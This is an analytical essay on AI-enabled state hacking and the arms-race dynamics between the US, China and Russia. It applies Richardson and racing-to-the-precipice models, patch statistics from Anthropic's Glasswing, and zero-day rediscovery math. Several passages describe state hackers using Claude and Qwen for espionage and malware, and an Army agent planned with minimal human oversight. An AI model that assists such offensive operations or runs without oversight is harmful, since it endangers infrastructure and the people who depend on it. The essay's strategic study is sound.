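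The American government also keeps some flaws secret. Since at least 2010, it has had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities its agencies find or keep them for spying and attack. The main difference is that American companies have no general duty to report every new flaw to the government. AI is narrowing that difference in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government first. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), an executive order in June also called for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to some advanced models.

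### Chinese AI and Chinese accusations

China's armed forces have made AI part of their doctrine. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and in 2024 China created a separate Cyberspace Force. In September 2026 the State Security Minister linked AI to military struggle. These are statements of ambition, however, and no Chinese project is publicly documented in as much detail as ECHOTRIBBLE.

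In the clearest alleged case of Chinese state hackers using AI, the 2025 espionage campaign, the hackers used an American model, Claude. They would need American models less today. Nextgov reported in July that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the leading American ones, and the British government's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro have since confirmed this. Kimi is a private company's model, not a state weapon, but China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the Ministry of State Security could probably get Moonshot's help if it wanted it. It is unknown whether the ministry has asked.

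China has made similar accusations against the United States. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. Chinese authorities also alleged attacks on energy, transport, water and telecommunications systems in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long-running operation against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the NSA began stealing data from employees' phones in 2022 and later tried to break into the centre's internal systems.

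Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for these claims. The general charge is credible, because the Snowden documents showed that the NSA had broken into servers at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The details are much less certain, especially the suggestion that the United States was preparing to disrupt Chinese infrastructure as well as spy on it. An intruder's purpose is as hard to establish here as with Volt Typhoon.

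### Russia

Very little is publicly known about Russia's use of AI for hacking. The best-known example is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025. Hackers posing as ministry officials had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

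Once running, LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. Google's security researchers, who also attributed it to APT28, described it in November 2025 as the first malware they had seen use a language model in a live operation. But the AI did not add much, since a programmer could have written such commands in advance and the attack still depended on someone opening an email. LAMEHUG was much less autonomous than the agents in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed a week or so later.

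The model it used was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Russia can therefore use AI without leading in its development. Russian hackers may have chosen Qwen because they lack a good model of their own, or because a free foreign one was convenient and hard to trace.

More is known about Russia's conventional tools. In 2023, several newspapers published leaked files from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor that worked for Russian military and intelligence agencies. The files described a system for collecting information on vulnerabilities across the internet and a training platform that covered attacks on rail and other transport systems. They do not show whether Russia had used either in a real operation. Russian doctrine treats hacking and propaganda as parts of a single "information confrontation" that continues in peace and war.

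No Russian equivalent of ECHOTRIBBLE is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Russia does not publish contract notices for such work and leaks like the Vulkan files are rare. Russia's record of destructive cyberattacks, including NotPetya, is a better reason to take Russia seriously than anything known about its AI.

### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That estimate is for general ability, not hacking.

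Tests by the British and American governments give a rough estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones at hacking. In July 2026, Kimi K3 got about as far through one simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, was about level with Mythos 5, from June. Both comparisons suggest a lag of four or five months, so the gap may be holding steady rather than closing. But two comparisons can't establish a trend, and the testers may not have given every model the same time and computing budget.

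At the doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a country five months ahead has models that can handle hacking tasks about twice as long as those its rival's models can handle. If progress speeds up, the same five-month lead will give a larger advantage.

These figures compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, so the true American lead could be larger. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and neither government discloses what its intelligence agencies have.

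A country's lead can also shrink when rivals use its models. Someone in China used Claude for espionage in 2025, and Russian hackers used a Chinese model that was free to anyone. Moonshot has published the weights (the trained parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and nobody can recall it. In hacking, Russia may therefore be only slightly further behind the United States than China is, even if Russia never trains a leading model.

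A state also needs more than AI for cyber operations. Ferren and colleagues judge that China's hacking apparatus rivals America's in sophistication and scale. They also think China can threaten systems the United States depends on, and that the United States lacks adequate defences or a credible deterrent. Better models could help American agencies find and fix flaws, but they do not remove the access China already has.

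The American government has also been slow to use what American companies have built. One official told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official could not yet build agents on the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. The Army's task force is evidently further along, but a five-month lead is short by the standards of a large bureaucracy. The Pentagon announced its new cyber strategy in April and had still not published it five months later.

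## Why would rivals race if both would be safer holding back?

The United States, China and Russia might all be safer if none of them built AI hacking tools. Each may still build them because it cannot be sure the others would hold back too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

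Jervis compares the choice between arming and holding back to two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, the outcome they all want most. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to be armed while the other is not. If they play only once, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both are worse off when both arm than when neither does. Reassurance may be enough to solve a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each side also needs a reason not to cheat.

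Governments can also overlook the option of holding back. In 1903 a British army memo considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and favoured building. As Jervis points out, the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

The dilemma gets worse when a government assumes that its rival knows it means no harm, because the government then sees any objection as a sign of the rival's guilt. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered any nation that felt threatened with a line from the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

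According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the reactions die down. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and nobody can tell the difference, because peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Experts disagree about whether attack is easier in cyberspace, but there is good evidence that offensive and defensive preparations there are hard to tell apart.

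### Breaking in to defend

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that two states that mean each other no harm may still find it prudent to break into each other's systems. One reason is that cyberattacks take a lot of preparation. A state can build a missile at home, but to do serious damage to a particular network it usually has to get inside first, study the network and adapt its tools. Even a state that only wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

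The other reason rivals race is defence. In the 2000s the NSA was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to a document Edward Snowden leaked, the agency's hackers got into five of the computers the group worked from. Buchanan recounts that they found the group's new tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. According to other leaked files, the NSA foresaw and blocked an intrusion against four top military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

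If the Chinese hackers had discovered the NSA in their computers, they would have had no easy way to know that it was there for defence. The NSA could also have decided later to use its access to attack. Buchanan notes that the attackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder has. Defense One (2017) applied the same reasoning to American implants, or hidden software, in Russian networks. Russia could see them as preparation for an attack and respond with "defensive" measures that would threaten the United States.

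Secrecy makes this cycle harder to break. An army can invite foreign observers to its exercises to reassure rivals, but an intruder who explains its purpose gives the victim a chance to throw it out. A victim who finds one intrusion cannot know how many others it has missed. According to the Modern War Institute's summary of the book, states that discover an intruder assume the worst and launch more intrusions of their own.

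That is probably too strong as a general rule. Buchanan himself expects the reaction to depend on how far the victim trusts the intruder and how important the network is, and he acknowledges that states have long tolerated spying. The leaked files are good evidence that states break in to defend themselves, but much weaker evidence of how victims react. The target also gives some clue to the intruder's purpose. Breaking into a hacker's computer makes sense as defence, but breaking into a water utility, as Volt Typhoon did, is much harder to explain that way.

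A rival's best AI models are another ambiguous target. A state that stole one could use it to prepare its defences or to attack, and the victim could not tell from the theft which use the thief intended.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to work out when such reactions die down and when they run away. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, the model has one equation for each country:

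dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels are changing. The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms, a and b, measure how much the burden of each country's own arms holds it back. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances unrelated to the other side's arms.

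Arms levels settle if the product of the restraint terms (ab) exceeds the product of the reaction terms (kl). For example, suppose that the restraint and grievance terms all equal 1 and that both countries react with the same strength, k. If k is less than 1, each country's arms settle at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, they never settle, because each increase provokes a response that outweighs the restraint. If both countries start with no arms, their levels develop as follows.

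| Reaction (k and l) | After 5 units of time | After 10 | After 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 | Never |

A small change in how strongly countries react can decide whether they settle into a costly balance or race endlessly. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart early on. After one unit of time, countries with a reaction of 0.9 have reached 0.95, and those with a reaction of 1.1 have reached 1.05.

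A race doesn't require hostility either. Suppose the grievance terms are −1, so that both countries are content, and the reaction is 1.1. The countries disarm if both start below a level of 10, but race without limit if both start above it. Florida State University's lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

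AI could push two countries into a runaway race by making hacking cheaper, which would weaken restraint. If both restraint terms in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, countries with a reaction of 0.9 would no longer settle at 10. They would race without end, because the product of their restraint terms (0.64) would be less than the product of their reaction terms (0.81).

Whether an arms race ends also depends on what each country reacts to. If each responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, their arms levels always settle, as the Florida State notes show. But if both insist on having, say, twice as much as the other, they can still race forever.

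Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a combined £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth fitted his equations closely and implied that reaction was stronger than restraint. But five years of budgets gave him only four data points, and he simplified the model by treating the two alliances as identical.

*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds delay to the model and finds that slow reactions can destabilise two countries that would otherwise settle. In the example with a reaction of 0.5, a delay of just over one unit of time is enough to produce ever-wider swings. This version assumes that countries are slow to respond both to their rival and to the burden of their own arms. If each responds to its own burden at once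 and only the news about its rival arrives late, countries that meet Richardson's condition still settle, however long the delay. Late discovery of intrusions, which may take years in cyberspace, is therefore not enough to cause a runaway race in this model.

### Racing to the precipice

Richardson's model covers how much countries build but not how carefully they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competitors can get ahead by taking risks. The paper is about the race to build the first very powerful AI, but it suggests the model also applies to other technologies where being first is a large advantage.

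Each team in the model is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its project succeeds. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team that becomes slightly less cautious is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. How it weighs the two depends on its enmity, which is how much it would mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team does best with a caution of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity, n is the number of teams, and μ is the highest capability a team can have.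 The larger μ is, the more skill matters in the race relative to risk-taking.

If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts it to 33 per cent with three teams and to zero with two. Doubling μ, which makes risk-taking less useful for winning, has the same effect. These percentages are not forecasts, but in the model a race is more dangerous when enmity is strong, when taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning and, in most versions, when there are more competitors.

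More information can also increase the risk. In the model, if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. But the model treats enmity as fixed, whereas secrecy between real states may increase it by feeding fear, as in the security dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust. Rivals might do best to know more about each other's intentions and safeguards, but less about exactly who is ahead.

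The model fits cyber competition only in part, because it assumes that the race ends when someone wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that leads in hacking has to defend its lead again when the next AI models arrive, and a state that is behind can still release something it cannot control. If two states each ran an independent 50 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75 per cent. But the model also leaves out states' selfish reasons to be careful. A hacking tool that spreads out of control may damage its owner's networks and reveal the flaws it relies on.

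Caution has a drawback when it means human oversight, because an agent that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and needs a connection to its operators. The minimal oversight planned for ECHOTRIBBLE fits the trade-off the model describes, but the published documents do not show that the US Army chose it out of fear of China or Russia.

### Is this really an arms race?

Both models treat capability as a number, but cyber weapons are hard to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is hard to count too. Nobody can therefore say whether the great powers' reaction to one another is closer to 0.9 or 1.1.

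This is a serious problem for forecasting with the models. Smith warns that Richardson's model is so loosely specified that researchers can keep trying different measures until one confirms what they already believed. Richardson himself called such equations a "caricature" in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951). But the danger remains, because states react to what they think their rivals have, and a state that cannot count its rivals' capabilities may overestimate them.

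A deeper objection is that states may not be reacting to each other at all. Military bureaucracies and arms companies have their own reasons to build, and the resulting buildup can look just like a race. Smith points out that pressures inside each country, or both countries reacting to a third, could produce the steady growth Richardson's model predicts. Studies of military spending offer only limited support for stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan were among the pairs that fit better, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers.

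The objection is stronger for AI than for warships, because companies build the best models mainly to sell them. If hacking skill is largely a by-product of general progress, as AISI believes, American models would get better at hacking even if China had no hackers. Companies can also benefit from talk of a race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

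If American companies are mainly competing with one another, an agreement with China would do little to slow them, and domestic rules might do more. But commercial competition does not explain why governments use these models against foreign networks. The NSA broke into Chinese hackers' computers because of what those hackers were doing. This is as clear a case of reaction as any on the public record.

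In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, partly because states spent too little on it, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because states that believed they were in a race might field systems they had not tested properly.

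Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are racing, at least towards superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) call arms race dynamics in military AI "already observable".

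These positions are compatible, because a country can compete hard over military uses of AI without racing to build superintelligence. The evidence for a race is stronger in hacking than in AI as a whole. The United States openly promises more offensive operations, and American agencies accuse China of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. The competitive part of Craig and Valeriano's definition of an arms race is therefore fairly well established. The rapid build-up is harder to confirm, since nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments knows how fast their programmes are growing. But the security dilemma can operate even if the build-up is slow.

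### Does restraint reward the cheat?

The most common argument against holding back is that it rewards cheaters. A state that gives up its hacking tools weakens itself, while a rival that only pretends to do so can hide its tools on a disk. Jervis considers the fear of such exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma. Even an honest government cannot guarantee that its successors will keep its word.

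Some people go further and argue that the more careful side has a duty to win. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for this. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead means a safer winner. But a government with room to slow down may not do so. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether a superintelligent AI would have the right goals. A lead of four or five months would also leave little time to slow down.

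The more vulnerable a state is, the more its rival can gain by cheating. Jervis argues that a state that can withstand being cheated does not have to react to every ambiguous sign, and can wait to see what its rival does. If American water and power companies could recover quickly from an attack, a secret Chinese arsenal would be less useful and restraint would be less risky. Improving recovery also threatens nobody, because a backup generator can't be used to break into a foreign network.

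Rivals also deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of later cooperation. Jervis suggests inspections, and breaking a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But the risk of losing cooperation deters cheating only if other states would notice it. Volt Typhoon had been active for almost two years before Microsoft described it publicly, so a state that cheats could gain a great deal before anyone responds.

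Other forms of restraint are worth having even if the rival cheats. A state that reports a flaw in widely used software protects its own hospitals and banks, whatever China or Russia does with the flaws they have found. A state that makes sure it can stop its own AI agents is less likely to damage its own networks. Reporting a flaw does give up a way into foreign systems, and keeping agents under control may slow an operation down.

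All these replies work best if the rival is mainly afraid. Jervis warns that people who understand the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as merely insecure, as Britain did with Hitler. China may be inside American infrastructure because it fears an American attack, because it wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or both. Reassurance could ease that fear but would do little about an ambition to take Taiwan.

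## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is slow to update its software. It already helps some companies that can fix their own code, and it may favour defenders more widely in the long run. The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend successfully. Jervis argues that the security dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier, so AI's effect on the balance also affects how hard the great powers feel they must race.

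Before the latest models arrived, experts disagreed about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in cyberspace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for each side. There is now more evidence for judging those arguments.

### One skill with two uses

A hospital's booking system might ask for a password on its front page but not on a second page that staff normally reach from there. A model that reads the code can detect the missing check. An attacker can use that flaw to get in, but finding it is also a large part of the repair for the company that wrote the system, because the company then knows what to add and can test the fix by trying the second page again.

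Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. Since the company cannot give a model only defensive skills, it vets the people who use it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of this approach with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for customers approved for defensive work. They blocked none for teams approved to test networks by attacking them, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards.

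Finding a flaw is also the easiest part of the defender's job to speed up. Someone still has to confirm the flaw is real, tell the right people, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. The hospital's billing program, for example, may have used the unprotected page for years, so adding a password could stop bills from going out. Once the patch is released, every hospital with the system has to install it. A model can search thousands of programs at once, but many of the later steps can't happen until a particular person acts. Defenders have to take each flaw through all these steps, even though an attacker may need only one good flaw.

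### Finding and fixing in practice

Writing the patch is no longer the main obstacle. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA announced that the systems had found 77 per cent of the flaws it planted (54) and patched 61 per cent (43), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They therefore patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and patched 11.

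But those patches only had to pass the organisers' tests. Nobody had to persuade a busy programmer to accept them or a hospital to install them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, faced both problems. Its partners search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic also searches open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 flaws that Anthropic counts as verified, though this is the number found, not the number fixed.

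Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside review, and knew of 629 patches, or about 12 per cent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gave the figures for 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6 per cent.

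In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. That explanation is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the flaws reported by that date would still have been open more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release quietly and has since removed some duplicate reports from its totals.

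Critics think the results are worse than that. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The ledger withholds details until a disclosure period ends, which may partly explain why this count is lower than the dashboard's 629. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

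Some of the flaws also matter less than Claude's ratings suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical in severity, but the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Sorting through such reports takes time away from the serious ones. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

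Companies that fix their own code move faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic scanning tool used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. They had paid staff and did not need outside permission to change the code. Together with DARPA's results, this suggests that the delay comes mostly from a shortage of people to check and approve repairs.

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before others had similar models, but Moonshot released the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro only six months after the programme began.

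### After the patch comes out

Announcing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, who can then target anyone who has not installed the patch. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the American think tank IAPS, reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures come from the website Zero Day Clock, which draws on 3,529 pairs of flaws and exploits.

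The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Recent figures may also be too low because they do not yet include flaws that take longer to exploit. If attackers first exploit an April 2026 flaw in 2028, it will not raise the average until then. IAPS thinks AI is likely contributing to the fall, but the figures cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as better organised criminals.

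Even a delay of several weeks would be too short for many operators of power stations, water plants and factories to install patches. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, which IAPS cites, only 15 per cent installed patches monthly or more often. In most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about shutting equipment down. The security company that ran the survey sells products for such equipment, but the reasons are believable, since a water plant, for example, cannot easily stop pumping to restart a computer.

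Old equipment often has to work with other old equipment, so updating one part can break another. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, says power and water systems often go years without updates for this reason, which is "very difficult to change". Hospitals have similar trouble taking machines offline for updates. Some manufacturers no longer issue patches for their older products, so when a flaw is found in one of them, an attacker can use it but the owner has no patch to install. The owner can still disconnect the machine from other networks or prepare to run it by hand.

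So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Glasswing found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring, but attackers may not need new flaws while so many old ones remain open, and the count might miss a state that used a new flaw carefully.

### When both sides spend more

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, the effects might be expected to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why they may not. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so as long as neither side finds more than N, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

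A × (N − D) / N

When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. When both find nearly all the flaws, the defender misses few that the attacker could use. The middle column below assumes a system with 100 flaws and two sides equally good at finding them. As both sides find more, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises and then falls. The last column assumes that the defender patches only half of what it finds.

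| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender patches all it finds | Usable if it patches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, the balance turns in their favour once each side finds more than half the flaws, but if they patch only half of what they find, it never turns, however good the search becomes. The open-source patch rate of 12 per cent is well below half, though it should rise as maintainers work through the reports. Mozilla's experience with Firefox is closer to the middle column.

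The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. But programmers write new code all the time, and The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can add security risks of their own. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence wins in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Developers have an important advantage because they can search a program before releasing it, when no attacker can exploit its flaws.

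Another assumption is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. Glasswing offers a hint of this. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates in the company's ledger as repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck, which noticed more than 1,600 of them, took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates suggest instead that Claude keeps finding the same flaws, or perhaps only that one flaw can show up in several ways. They are weak evidence about whether Chinese and American models would find the same ones.

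### Skills and organisation

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance between attack and defence. A balance exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and it depends on what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. Slayton thinks cost depends most on how well an organisation manages complicated technology. Attackers have often succeeded because their victims managed it badly.

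Her main case is Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's centrifuges. She estimates that it very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders, because damaging physical equipment required detailed knowledge of how the plant worked. The attackers probably thought delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth far more than the attack cost. Defence can therefore cost less than attack and still fail against a state that values its goal highly enough.

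Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, thinks models like Mythos have made such views out of date. He argues that an attacking model needs to find only one flaw, while a defending model has to find and patch all of them. He adds that no amount of spending on defensive AI will speed up the bureaucracy that delays defenders, such as procurement, certification and regulatory approval.

These are failures of organisation, so Krishnan's evidence supports Slayton more than he acknowledges. His claim that attackers need only one flaw is also too simple. An intruder still has to cross the network unnoticed, and a good security team has many chances to catch them. Krishnan is more convincing about timing. A hospital may eventually learn to patch within a day, but attackers can start using a new model the week it comes out.

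AI may also change how many skilled people attack and defence require. If attackers can use a model to work out from manuals how an unfamiliar plant operates, an attack like Stuxnet could need fewer specialists. The same model could help a small water company that has never had a security team, provided that the company can afford it and has someone to act on the advice. Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that attack and defence need similar skills. A military could therefore stay ready to attack by training its people on defence, which would also make its own country's networks safer.

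AI could also help defenders on average and still leave them worse off against the rare attack that spreads everywhere. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an economy in which many institutions rely on the same AI model. In their model, attackers' advantage in system-wide disasters grows as both sides improve, because defenders have to improve their detection each time attackers advance, whereas removing a dangerous function protects against every later attacker. The result depends on the assumption that no check can catch an irreversible action in time, and the model's numbers are only illustrative.

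### A zero-day in the drawer

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in an email program used by a rival's ministries and by hospitals at home. It could protect the hospitals by telling the manufacturer, or keep the flaw secret for use in a crisis that might come in five years. Keeping it secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it before then.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked at duplicate reports of flaws in browsers and other popular software and estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The difference may arise because many people search popular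 software at the same time, whereas the owners of a private collection may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice.

If someone has the same chance r of finding the flaw each year, the chance that it is found within five years is 1 − (1 − r)⁵. The 50 per cent in the last row is an assumption about what AI might do, because nobody has measured the rate since models became this good at finding flaws.

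| Chance of rediscovery each year | Chance within five years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 12 years |
| 15% | 56% | 4 years |
| 20% | 67% | 3 years |
| 50% | 97% | 1 year |

At RAND's rate, the agency has a three in four chance that its flaw is still secret after five years. At 50 per cent a year, the chance is 3 per cent. The agency loses its weapon if the manufacturer finds the flaw, but if the rival finds it, hospitals in the agency's own country are in danger and nobody has warned them. Faster rediscovery therefore makes hoarding less useful and more dangerous at home, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws so they can be fixed.

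There is a little evidence that rediscovery is speeding up. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have found the same cryptographic weaknesses, since both disclosed some, but the companies have not said whether they match.

Faster rediscovery could also push a state to act sooner. Suppose the flaw would be worth 100 points to the agency in a crisis two years from now, and 40 points if used today. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7 per cent a year, the flaw has an 89 per cent chance of lasting two years, so waiting is worth 89 points and the agency waits. If it is 50 per cent a year, the flaw has a 25 per cent chance of lasting, so waiting is worth 25 points and the agency is better off using it now. The easiest way to do that in peacetime is to break into the ministries and leave hidden access that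 will still work after the flaw is patched. A state could end up with fewer secret flaws and more pre-positioning, which worsens the security dilemma.

The pressure would be weaker for a state that could easily replace the flaws it lost. IAPS expects that countries with enough computing power could search for flaws in a target's software whenever they needed one, instead of keeping a stockpile. A state with an old stockpile and weaker AI would risk losing flaws it couldn't easily replace if it waited. It might feel the most pressure in a crisis, when it would also expect its rival to be searching hardest.

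All of this matters less for equipment that owners rarely update. A flaw in a water plant's control system can remain useful to attackers for years after the manufacturer releases a patch, so they have less reason to hoard secret flaws or to hurry.

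## How far have past cyberattacks spread beyond their targets, and what did they cost?

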